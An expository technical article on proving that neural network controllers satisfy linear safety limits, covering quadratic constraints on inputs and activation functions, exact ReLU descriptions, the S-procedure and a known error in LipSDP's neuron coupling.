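# Certifying Linear Safety Constraints on Neural Network Controllers with Semidefinite Feasibility Tests

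## The safety question for a network in a control loop

A neural network controller takes measurements of a physical system and returns the next command, such as a motor torque, steering angle, or thrust. Engineers usually want the system to stay within certain limits, many of which are linear inequalities, such as a maximum torque or speed. Certification by semidefinite programming can prove, before the machine runs, that the network respects a linear limit for every measurement in a stated range. The proof is a list of numbers, called multipliers, that make a particular matrix negative semidefinite. Anyone who has the network's weights and the multipliers can recheck it.

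### Networks, plants and closed loops

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. With x for the input and h₀ = x, the layers are

hₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖhₖ + bₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, ℓ − 1,

and the output is f(x) = Wₗhₗ + bₗ. Each entry of a hidden vector hₖ is one neuron, and the number that goes into its activation function is its pre-activation. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

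Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three ReLU neurons. The neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two values and subtracts the third. The second value minus the third is x₂, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then changes the weights to less tidy numbers, like those training produces. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It still seems to approximate the maximum, but its formula no longer makes clear what it does.

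The plant is the physical system being controlled. If it is linear, its state changes from one time step to the next according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where xₜ is the state and uₜ the command. A standard test case is the double integrator, an object that moves along a line and whose state is its position p and velocity v. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a command u changes the velocity to v + u and the position to p + v + 0.5u over one second. When a network f supplies the command, plant and network form a closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Bf(xₜ). The network's output then affects its next input, so a small error can grow over time.

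Many of these networks are trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem at every time step. MPC finds the best sequence of commands over the next few steps, according to a chosen objective, that keeps the predicted states and the commands within their limits. It applies the first command, then repeats the process from the next measurement. This can be too slow for real-time use. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) needed a new torque command every millisecond, but their optimiser took 115.9 milliseconds on average. They solved the problem offline for 1.5 million sampled situations and trained a network on the solutions, which reduced the time to 0.24 milliseconds. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and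 colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a rotating pendulum and raised the control rate from 1.4 to 1,000 commands per second. For the double integrator, Hu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 10 and 5 neurons, on only 2,420 pairs of state and command.

Running the network is faster than solving the optimisation problem, but the network only approximates the problem's solutions. The limits on state and command were constraints in that problem, and De Baecke and colleagues note that plain imitation does not guarantee that the network keeps to them. Hu and colleagues clip the output to the permitted range, which keeps the command within its limits, but a permitted command can still drive the plant into a forbidden state.

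### The question

The engineer fixes an input set X, the set of network inputs over which the property must hold. For the double integrator it might contain all positions from 2.5 to 3 combined with all velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. A vector c and a number d then describe the limit, and the question is:

does c·f(x) ≤ d hold for every x in X?

An equivalent question is whether the largest value of c·f(x) over X is at most d.

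An actuator limit already has this form. If the command must lie between −1 and 1, we check separately whether f(x) ≤ 1 (c = 1) and whether −f(x) ≤ 1 (c = −1).

A limit on the next state involves the network's input as well as its output. Suppose the velocity v must not fall below −1. The next velocity is v + f(x), so the requirement is −v − f(x) ≤ 1, which is still linear in v and f(x) together. For a ReLU network, one can also build the plant into the network. Two extra neurons per layer carry v forward as max(0, v) − max(0, −v), and the output layer adds v to the command. The function f in the safety question then maps the present state to the next one.

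Other networks score each option and choose the one with the highest score. To show that option j scores highest for every input in X, one proves fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for each other option i. Here c has a 1 in place i, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. With ten options, there are nine inequalities to prove. Image classifiers are the most common example, with X as the set of all small alterations of one image.

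Properties of real systems can also be written as linear constraints. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The file format of the yearly verification competition also consists of linear constraints on inputs and outputs, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

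### Why samples do not settle it, and why exact answers are expensive

Testing a network on many inputs can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but it cannot prove that the property holds for every input. In Bollig's second network, the pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) might suggest that the output never falls below the larger input, but the pair (4, 93) gives 92.79, which is less than 93. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which proves a specification, from falsification, which searches for counterexamples and gives a weaker guarantee.

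A statistical bound shows how much weaker a guarantee from simulation is than one that covers every trajectory. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 trajectories of their wrench and counted a success when the network stayed within 2% of the MPC command throughout. The success rate was 97.99%, so they conclude with 99% confidence that the true rate is at least 97.1%. If every simulated trajectory had succeeded, the same calculation would have given a lower bound of 99.1%, not 100%. The result also depends on how the samples are drawn. The wrench network has six inputs, and a block that spans a tenth of each input's range fills only a millionth of the input space. If the network fails only in that block, 35,000 points drawn uniformly at random have about a 97% chance of missing it.

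An exact answer is possible for ReLU networks, because each neuron is either on (it passes its pre-activation) or off (it returns zero). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and a linear program finds the largest value of c·f(x) on the part of X that produces this pattern. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for each of the aircraft networks, with their 300 neurons.

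Good algorithms skip most of the patterns, and Katz and colleagues did prove several properties of those networks. They also proved that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true, and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron checks a clause:

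y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for m clauses, and the sum reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. Whoever can prove that the sum is at most m − 1 for every input has therefore proved that the puzzle has none. (Some further neurons deal with inputs strictly between 0 and 1.)

The difficulty remains even for small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with just one layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four neurons wide, where all the difficulty must come from depth. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even approximating the worst-case output of such narrow networks to within a fixed error is NP-hard.

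### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if it never passes a false property, and complete if it also never rejects a true one. Katz and colleagues prove that their algorithm is both, but its running time can grow exponentially. Soundness is essential for a safety claim because a false pass puts an unsafe controller on the machine, while a false alarm only creates extra work.

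The semidefinite test is sound but incomplete. It replaces the network with a looser description that allows everything the network does and some things it never does, then checks whether the inequality can be proved for all of them. If it can, the inequality holds for the network too. A failed test is inconclusive, because the failure may be due to behavior that only the looser description allows. Other incomplete methods make the same tradeoff with different descriptions, such as linear upper and lower bounds carried through the layers.

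### Half-spaces, matrices and semidefinite programs

The points y with c·y ≤ d form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The overlap of several half-spaces is a polyhedron, and each of its flat sides is a facet. The state limits of the double integrator, position between −5 and 5 and velocity between −1 and 1, form a rectangle with four facets, so proving that the next state lies inside it means proving four inequalities.

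The other ingredient is a kind of matrix. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z, and negative semidefinite if −M is positive semidefinite. Take the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, 4), where t is a number still to be chosen. For this matrix

zᵀMz = z₁² + 2t·z₁z₂ + 4z₂².

When t = 1, the expression equals (z₁ + z₂)² + 3z₂², which is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. When t = 3, the matrix is not positive semidefinite, because the vector (−3, 1) gives 9 − 18 + 4 = −5. The matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its determinant, 4 − t², is nonnegative, which means −2 ≤ t ≤ 2.

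The entries of M depend linearly on the unknown t, so the requirement M ⪰ 0 is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A feasibility test checks whether any value of t satisfies it, and in this case t = 0 does. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to such inequalities. The smallest t that satisfies this one is −2.

Setting z to the vector (x, 1) shows how this helps with verification. The expression becomes x² + 2tx + 4, and M ⪰ 0 guarantees that it is non-negative for every real number x. A single matrix condition therefore proves infinitely many inequalities, as a claim about every input in X requires. In the test for a network, z holds the inputs, all the neuron values and a final 1, so the small double-integrator network, without clipping, needs a matrix with 18 rows. The unknowns are the multipliers. Under mild conditions, the time needed to solve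 an SDP to a given accuracy grows only polynomially with its size, unlike the time needed to search through on-off patterns. The growth is still steep enough to matter for large networks.

### Where the method comes from

Control theorists used multipliers long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In the 1960s and 1970s, they studied loops in which one component, such as a valve that saturates, was nonlinear or imperfectly known. They replaced the component with a quadratic inequality that its input and output always satisfy, and used weighted sums of such inequalities to prove that the loop was stable. Deriving a new quadratic inequality from known ones in this way became known as the S-procedure. Fast solvers for LMIs appeared around 1990 and let engineers use a computer to choose many multipliers.

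Machine learning researchers came to semidefinite programs (SDPs) through a different problem, proving that no small alteration of an image could change a classifier's answer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes each ReLU by linear and quadratic constraints and relaxes the resulting problem to an SDP. The method works for any number of layers, while an earlier semidefinite formulation covered only one hidden layer. It could certify networks that were trained without the method in mind, including a moderate-sized classifier of handwritten digits.

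Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, applied tools from control theory. Their method, DeepSDP, treats an activation function like the saturating valve, so it also covers functions other than the ReLU. It proves safety through a feasibility test, with a separate LMI for each facet of the safe region. A year later, Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to the closed loop with Reach-SDP, which adds a linear plant and bounds the states it can reach at each step. They proved that their double integrator gets from the input set described above to a small region around the origin in six steps without breaking its limits. They also verified one second of flight for a simulated quadrotor controlled by a network with 64 hidden neurons.

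## Quadratic constraints on inputs and activation functions

A quadratic constraint (QC) is a quadratic inequality that holds at every point of a set. Fazlyab and colleagues write it with a symmetric matrix P. A set X satisfies the QC defined by P if

(x, 1)ᵀ P (x, 1) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The 1 at the end of the vector lets the quadratic form include linear and constant terms. DeepSDP describes both the input set and the activation functions with constraints of this form, so that it can later combine them in a single matrix.

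### Input sets

In the double-integrator example, the position p lies between 2.5 and 3. Both p − 2.5 and 3 − p are then non-negative, and so is their product:

(p − 2.5)(3 − p) = −p² + 5.5p − 7.5 ≥ 0.

The matrix form of this inequality, for the vector (p, 1), has the coefficient of p² in the top left, half the coefficient of p in each off-diagonal entry, and the constant in the bottom right. Its rows are (−1, 2.75) and (2.75, −7.5). The inequality describes the interval exactly, because outside the interval exactly one of the two factors is negative and the inequality fails.

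A box needs one such inequality per coordinate, (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits. Any sum of these inequalities with non-negative weights is also a QC. With the velocity v between −0.25 and 0.25, the sum is

γ₁(p − 2.5)(3 − p) + γ₂(v + 0.25)(0.25 − v) ≥ 0,

and its matrix for (p, v, 1) has the rows (−γ₁, 0, 2.75γ₁), (0, −γ₂, 0) and (2.75γ₁, 0, 0.0625γ₂ − 7.5γ₁). The weights γ₁ and γ₂ are multipliers, which the solver will choose. A single choice describes the box only loosely. For γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 the inequality becomes (p − 2.75)² + v² ≤ 0.125, which is a disc through the four corners of the box. All the choices together do describe it exactly: if a point has one coordinate out of range, giving weight to that coordinate alone excludes the point.

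An ellipsoid is the set of points with ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, and squaring both sides gives 1 − (Ax + b)ᵀ(Ax + b) ≥ 0. This inequality is already quadratic and describes the ellipsoid exactly, so it needs only one multiplier μ ≥ 0. The matrix is μ times the one with block rows (−AᵀA, −Aᵀb) and (−bᵀA, 1 − bᵀb).

For a polytope, the polyhedron given by linear inequalities Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ, call sᵢ = hᵢ − Hᵢx the slack of inequality i. Inside the polytope every slack is non-negative, and so is the product sᵢsⱼ of any two. A triangle with the sides x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, for example, satisfies

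x₁x₂ ≥ 0, x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0 and x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0.

In general, m inequalities yield m(m − 1)/2 products. If Γ is a symmetric matrix of their non-negative weights with zeros on the diagonal, the weighted sum is (Hx − h)ᵀΓ(Hx − h) ≥ 0. The matrix of this quadratic form in (x, 1) has the block rows (HᵀΓH, −HᵀΓh) and (−hᵀΓH, hᵀΓh).

Product inequalities can admit points outside the polytope, because two negative slacks have a positive product. For example, the quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 gives the single product inequality x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which the opposite quadrant also satisfies. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore require that no point violate all the original inequalities at once. Every bounded, non-empty polytope meets this condition, and its product inequalities describe it exactly. To see why, suppose a point x outside the polytope satisfies all the product inequalities. Some slack at x is negative,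 so no slack there can be positive, or the product of the two would be negative. Now take a point x₀ in the polytope and move from it in a straight line directly away from x. Every slack is at least as large at x₀ as at x, and slacks are linear, so none decreases along the way. The line therefore never leaves the polytope, which is impossible if the polytope is bounded.

For unbounded sets, the condition is slightly too weak. For example, the inequalities x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 describe a half-line, and no point violates all three. But the point (1, 0) lies outside the half-line and still satisfies all the QCs, because it makes every product zero. This rarely matters in practice because input sets for controllers are nearly always bounded.

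### Deleting the activation functions

A function satisfies a QC if every point on its graph does. Let z stand for the pre-activations of some neurons and y = φ(z) for their outputs. The condition on a symmetric matrix Q is then

(z, φ(z), 1)ᵀ Q (z, φ(z), 1) ≥ 0 for every z.

Fazlyab and colleagues replace the equation y = φ(z) with inequalities that follow from it. Each z still depends on the previous layer through the same weights and biases, but y can now be any number that satisfies the inequalities. The real network's values are among those permitted, so any property that holds for all permitted values also holds for the network.

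The network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) returns |x|. Suppose its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the only constraint we keep is that each neuron's output lies between zero and its pre-activation. At x = 1, the first neuron's output can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the second's can be anything from −1 to 0. Across all inputs, the sum of the two outputs is at most 1, which proves f(x) ≤ 1. But the sum can be as low as −1, so this constraint is too weak to prove f(x) ≥ 0, even though the network satisfies it. Adding the inequality y ≥ 0 for each neuron's output y rules out negative sums. The method can prove a true property only if the chosen inequalities imply it.

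### Sector, slope and value bounds

Three kinds of inequality cover most activation functions.

A sector bound confines the graph to a double wedge between two lines through the origin, y = αz and y = βz. A point lies in the wedge if

(y − αz)(y − βz) ≤ 0.

Multiplying this out, reversing the sign and doubling gives a quadratic form in (z, y) whose matrix has the rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2).

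A slope restriction requires the chord between any two points on the activation function's graph to have a slope between α and β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the graph never falls and never rises more steeply than 45 degrees, but it can be shifted up or down by any amount.

A value bound, l ≤ y ≤ u, keeps the graph of the activation function in a horizontal band. Its quadratic constraint is (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0, which has the same form as the constraint for an interval.

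An activation function can satisfy some of these conditions and not others. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it satisfies a value bound and a slope restriction. (Fazlyab and colleagues list its slope as between 0 and 1, which is valid but loose, since the slope never exceeds 1/4.) It satisfies no sector bound, because a sector bound requires the function to be 0 at z = 0, and the sigmoid is 0.5 there. A function that returns 0 for z below 1 and z otherwise stays inside the sector from 0 to 1, but it satisfies no slope restriction, because chords across its jump at z = 1 can be arbitrarily steep. The chord from z = 0.99 to z = 1, for example, has a slope of 100. ReLU satisfies the sector bound and the slope restriction with α = 0 and β = 1, but has no upper value bound. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, satisfies all three conditions. It is an S-shaped curve that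 rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin.

A slope-restricted function that passes through the origin also satisfies the sector bound with the same α and β, since the origin can serve as one end of the chord.

### An exact description of ReLU

The sector bound for ReLU, y(y − z) ≤ 0, permits the whole wedge between the lines y = 0 and y = z. The graph of ReLU runs along the edge of that wedge, so the inequality can become an equality. Hu and colleagues use the description

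y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z.

The equality holds only on the lines y = 0 and y = z. The condition y ≥ z restricts the first line to z ≤ 0, and y ≥ 0 restricts the second to z ≥ 0. Together, the two remaining half-lines are exactly the graph of y = max(0, z).

To obtain the matrix, multiply zy − y² = 0 by a number λ, y − z ≥ 0 by ν and y ≥ 0 by η, then add and double:

2λ(zy − y²) + 2ν(y − z) + 2ηy ≥ 0.

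The multipliers ν and η must be non-negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse its inequality. λ may have either sign, since it multiplies an expression that equals zero. The matrix for the vector (z, y, 1) has rows (0, λ, −ν), (λ, −2λ, ν + η) and (−ν, ν + η, 0).

### Bounds computed beforehand

These constraints hold for every z, but over a limited input set a neuron receives only a limited range of values. Interval arithmetic can quickly bound that range before the test by setting each of the neuron's inputs to the end of its range that makes z smallest, then to the end that makes z largest. If a neuron in the double-integrator controller computes z = p + 2v − 1, then on the input set z is at least 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 and at most 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the neuron is always on. A neuron with z = −p + v + 2 has a range of −1.25 to −0.25, so it is always off. For z = p + v − 2.7 the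 range is −0.45 to 0.55, so the neuron may be on or off. The resulting output ranges serve as input ranges for the next layer. Because the calculation treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently, its ranges tend to grow too wide in deeper layers.

Knowing that a neuron is always on or always off lets the solver choose from a larger family of valid matrices. If the neuron is always on, its output equals its pre-activation, so y ≥ z holds with equality and that constraint's multiplier ν may be negative. If it is always off, y ≥ 0 holds with equality and η may be negative. Fazlyab and colleagues ran this interval calculation before all their experiments.

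A neuron that may be on or off also benefits from known bounds. Suppose z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and draw the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which passes above the kink of the ReLU graph. Let q(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l) be its height at z. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, describe the graph over this range by

y(y − z) = 0, y(y − q(z)) ≤ 0 and (y − z)(y − q(z)) ≤ 0.

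On the line y = 0, the last of these constraints becomes z·q(z) ≤ 0, which holds only for z between l and 0. On the line y = z, the middle constraint holds only for z between 0 and u. The three constraints therefore fix both the shape of the function and the range of its input. Keeping the earlier description and adding (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0 would take four constraints.

The proof depends on correct bounds. If a programming error or careless rounding marks a neuron as always on when it can switch off, the looser system no longer covers everything the real network can do, and the proof is invalid.

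### Local sectors for tanh

The sector from 0 to 1 describes tanh poorly when z is large. At z = 3, it allows any output from 0 to 3, while the true value is 0.995. Adding a value bound excludes outputs above 1 but still allows any output from 0 to 1.

Precomputed bounds on the input z narrow the sector that contains tanh. The ratio tanh(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve, and it shrinks as z moves away from zero in either direction. If z lies between −1 and 2, the ratio ranges from tanh(2)/2 = 0.48 to 1, its value at the origin, so the sector from 0.48 to 1 is valid. If z lies between 1 and 2, the ratio stays between 0.48 and tanh(1)/1 = 0.76, which permits outputs from 0.72 to 1.14 at z = 1.5. Since tanh is increasing, its output on this range also lies between tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(2) = 0.96. Adding this bound narrows the permitted outputs at z = 1.5 to between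 0.76 and 0.96, which includes the true value of 0.91.

Fazlyab and colleagues also intersect several wedges. The slope restriction holds for chords from any point on the curve, so a wedge's tip can sit anywhere on the graph. The intersection of three such wedges follows the curve much more closely than one wedge does. Because the graph of tanh does not consist of pieces of algebraic curves, a finite list of quadratic inequalities can enclose it but not match it exactly, so a gap always remains between the looser system and the network.

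Local constraints are still used for controllers. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction-Diffusion PDEs* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a network that imitates model predictive control (MPC) and steers an unstable reaction-diffusion process from one end of its domain.

### Neurons that share an activation function

The constraints so far treat each neuron separately. But all the neurons in a network normally use the same function φ, so the points (zᵢ, yᵢ) and (zⱼ, yⱼ) of any two neurons lie on the same graph. The slope restriction applies to the chord between them. For ReLU this gives

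(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ).

In words, the neuron with the larger pre-activation has an output at least as large, and the outputs differ by no more than the pre-activations do. Sector bounds alone do not guarantee this. With z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, they permit y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, but the constraint on the pair rules out this reversed order. Control theorists call φ a repeated nonlinearity.

With a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for each pair, the weighted sum is 2zᵀTy − 2yᵀTy ≥ 0. Here T is a symmetric matrix to which each pair adds λᵢⱼ in the diagonal places i and j and −λᵢⱼ in the two off-diagonal places that link them. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the single-neuron multipliers λᵢ. Adding the single-neuron constraints gives the full matrix for a set of ReLU neurons, with the block rows

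(0, Λ + T, −ν), (Λ + T, −2(Λ + T), ν + η) and (−νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0).

If both neurons in a pair are always on, or both are always off, the pair's inequality becomes an equality, so λᵢⱼ may also be negative.

It is safer to derive these blocks from the scalar inequalities when implementing the method. DeepSDP's formula for neurons with precomputed bounds gives the middle block as −2T, without Λ, although its formula for unbounded neurons and the one in Reach-SDP both include the diagonal part. For a single neuron with λ = −1 and the other multipliers zero, the matrix without Λ gives the inequality −2zy ≥ 0, which is false for a ReLU at z = 1, so a test that uses this matrix could pass an unsafe network.

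A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. The small double-integrator network, with 15 hidden neurons, has 105 pairs, while an aircraft network with 300 has 44,850. For ReLU, the exact description of each neuron already implies the pair constraints. Adding them can still help because the test uses weighted sums of constraints, and the extra inequalities make more sums available.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested this on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and 10 neurons per layer, enclosing the possible outputs in a six-sided polygon. Including the pairs of neurons made the polygon tighter, especially for deep networks. The benefit came from pairs in different layers, and dropping the pairs within a layer did not loosen the polygon. Most of the remaining pairs were also redundant, but the researchers had no way to tell in advance which to keep. The networks had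 random weights, so a trained controller may behave differently.

### Why the same coupling fails for differences

A similar constraint led to an error in a related method. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs, a measure of how strongly the output can react to a change of input. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded it with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. The proof compares two runs of the network, on x and on x′. Let Δzᵢ and Δyᵢ be the changes in the pre-activation and the output of neuron i between the runs. The slope restriction for ReLU gives

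Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

for each neuron, and this is correct. The most accurate version of LipSDP also coupled pairs of neurons, with the inequality

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with two ReLU neurons. In one run the pre-activations are 0 and 1, and in the other they are −1.5 and 0. The changes in pre-activation are 1.5 and 1, but the changes in output are 0 and 1, because the first neuron is off in one run and only on the verge of switching on in the other. The left side is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Pauli and colleagues print −2 for twice this quantity, where the arithmetic gives −3, but only the sign matters.)

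The coupling in DeepSDP is valid because it compares two neurons in the same run, and both points lie on the graph of φ. A pair (Δzᵢ, Δyᵢ) instead lies on the graph of φ shifted to put that neuron's starting point at the origin. Two neurons with different starting points therefore have different curves, and nothing restricts the slope of a line joining a point on one curve to a point on the other.

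The error can make the bound far too small. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh neurons whose output follows a cosine to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet LipSDP with coupling accepted an arbitrarily small L. Both neurons multiply the input by −1 and differ only in their biases, so Δz₁ and Δz₂ are always equal. The false inequality then becomes −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0, which forces Δy₁ = Δy₂. Since the output is y₂ − y₁ plus a constant, this would mean that the output never changes. The error also undermines the original report that the coupled version came remarkably close to a simple lower bound on the true constant, because the false inequality could have made the reported values too small.

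Pauli and colleagues corrected LipSDP by dropping the coupling and keeping one non-negative multiplier per neuron, which LipSDP already allowed. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP in this corrected form.

A valid coupling for differences does exist. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that any two ReLU neurons satisfy

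(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If the two pre-activations change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and Δy₁Δy₂ is not negative. If they change in opposite directions, each output still changes by no more than its pre-activation, so Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ Δz₁Δz₂. The left side is then at least Δz₁² + Δz₂².

### The complete set for ReLU

Researchers had derived QCs for ReLU from one property at a time. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), for instance, derives some from the fact that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterized all the matrices that define a valid QC without linear or constant terms for a layer of n ReLU neurons.

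For one neuron with input z and output y, the general quadratic constraint (QC) is az² + 2bzy + cy² ≥ 0. When the neuron is off, y = 0 and the constraint requires a ≥ 0. When it is on, y = z and the constraint requires a + 2b + c ≥ 0. The QC is valid exactly when a, b and c meet both conditions.

With n neurons, the same argument applies to each of the 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Each pattern fixes the signs of the pre-activations, so the constraint becomes a quadratic expression in the magnitudes |z₁|, …, |zₙ|, which must be non-negative for all non-negative magnitudes. A matrix with this property is called copositive. Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For example, 2v₁v₂ is non-negative for all non-negative v₁ and v₂, but equals −2 at (1, −1). A matrix defines a valid QC exactly when the resulting matrix for every pattern is copositive.

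That number makes the complete set impractical for large layers. Copositivity is also hard to check, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can handle. They obtained tighter bounds than the usual constraints give in two small examples, one bounding the gain of a recurrent network and the other the Lipschitz constant of a simple feedforward network. For larger networks, the complete set is more useful as a source of new constraints, and they found their coupling for differences this way.

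They also proved that only two functions satisfy every constraint in the set, ReLU and its mirror image min(0, z). No constraint of this kind can distinguish the two, because a quadratic expression without linear terms has the same value at (z, y) and (−z, −y). The constant 1 in DeepSDP's vector removes the ambiguity by allowing the linear inequality y ≥ 0, which min(0, z) violates for every negative z.

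## The feasibility test for one linear inequality

DeepSDP bounds the network's output by adding together the quadratic constraints on its inputs and neurons, each multiplied by a suitable weight. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure.

### The S-procedure

Let g₁, …, gₘ be quadratic functions that are non-negative at every point of some region, and let g₀ be the target, a quadratic function that should never be positive there. Suppose non-negative multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ exist such that

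g₀(r) + τ₁g₁(r) + … + τₘgₘ(r) ≤ 0 for every vector r.

Inside the region, all the terms after g₀(r) are non-negative, so g₀(r) cannot be positive. If a constraint is an equality, gᵢ(r) = 0, its multiplier may have either sign.

For example, the points of the unit disc satisfy 1 − r₁² − r₂² ≥ 0. To prove that r₁ ≤ 1 on the disc, take 2(r₁ − 1) as the target and 1 as the multiplier:

2(r₁ − 1) + (1 − r₁² − r₂²) = −(r₁ − 1)² − r₂².

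The right side is never positive, which completes the proof. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out the brackets. *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms, A Dissipativity Approach* (2022) notes that researchers usually prove such inequalities case by case, with the triangle inequality and similar tools, while the S-procedure produces the identities systematically.

The weighted sum is quadratic in r, so it equals (r, 1)ᵀM(r, 1) for some symmetric matrix M. It is nonpositive for every vector r exactly when M is negative semidefinite, which a computer can check. If M is negative semidefinite, the sum is nonpositive by definition. Conversely, if the sum is nonpositive for every r, then for t ≠ 0 the value (r, t)ᵀM(r, t) is t² times the sum at r/t, so it is also nonpositive, and the case t = 0 follows by continuity. Since M depends linearly on the multipliers, finding multipliers that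 make M negative semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) feasibility problem.

*A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) traces the practical use of the method to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in the 1940s. The S stands for stability, the original application. Yakubovich supplied the theory about thirty years later, when he proved that with one constraint the method almost never misses a true inequality.

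### When the S-procedure misses true inequalities

*A Fresh Geometrical Look at the General S-Procedure* (2021) calls the S-procedure lossless when every true target has multipliers that prove it. Yakubovich proved that it is lossless for a single quadratic constraint g₁(r) ≥ 0 if g₁(r) > 0 at some point, a result called the S-lemma. The disc has such points, so the S-procedure can prove every true quadratic inequality on it. The S-lemma also applies to a network with an ellipsoidal input set if each neuron is either on for every input in the set or off for every input, because the network is then a linear function plus a constant and the ellipsoid is the only constraint.

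Summaries of the theorem sometimes omit the strictly feasible point, as *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) does. But *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (2014) notes that without such a point the equivalence fails for some targets. Suppose an engineer enters a sensor reading that is always 3 as an interval with both ends at 3. Its constraint is (x − 3)(3 − x) ≥ 0, or −(x − 3)² ≥ 0, which holds only at x = 3. The claim x ≤ 3 is true, but

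2(x − 3) − τ(x − 3)²

is positive for x slightly above 3, whatever the value of τ. A large enough τ does prove x ≤ 3.001, or any other limit above 3. It is better to substitute 3 into the first layer and remove the input.

With several constraints, the S-procedure is sufficient but generally not lossless. Pólik and Terlaky show this with the inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. Together they imply uv ≥ 1, so the target 1 − uv is never positive. The weighted sum is

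1 − uv + τ₁(u² − 1) + τ₂(v² − 1) + τ₃u + τ₄v.

If τ₁ is positive, the sum becomes positive for v = 0 and large u, so τ₁ must be zero, and τ₂ must be zero for the same reason. But then the sum equals 1 at u = v = 0, so no multipliers work.

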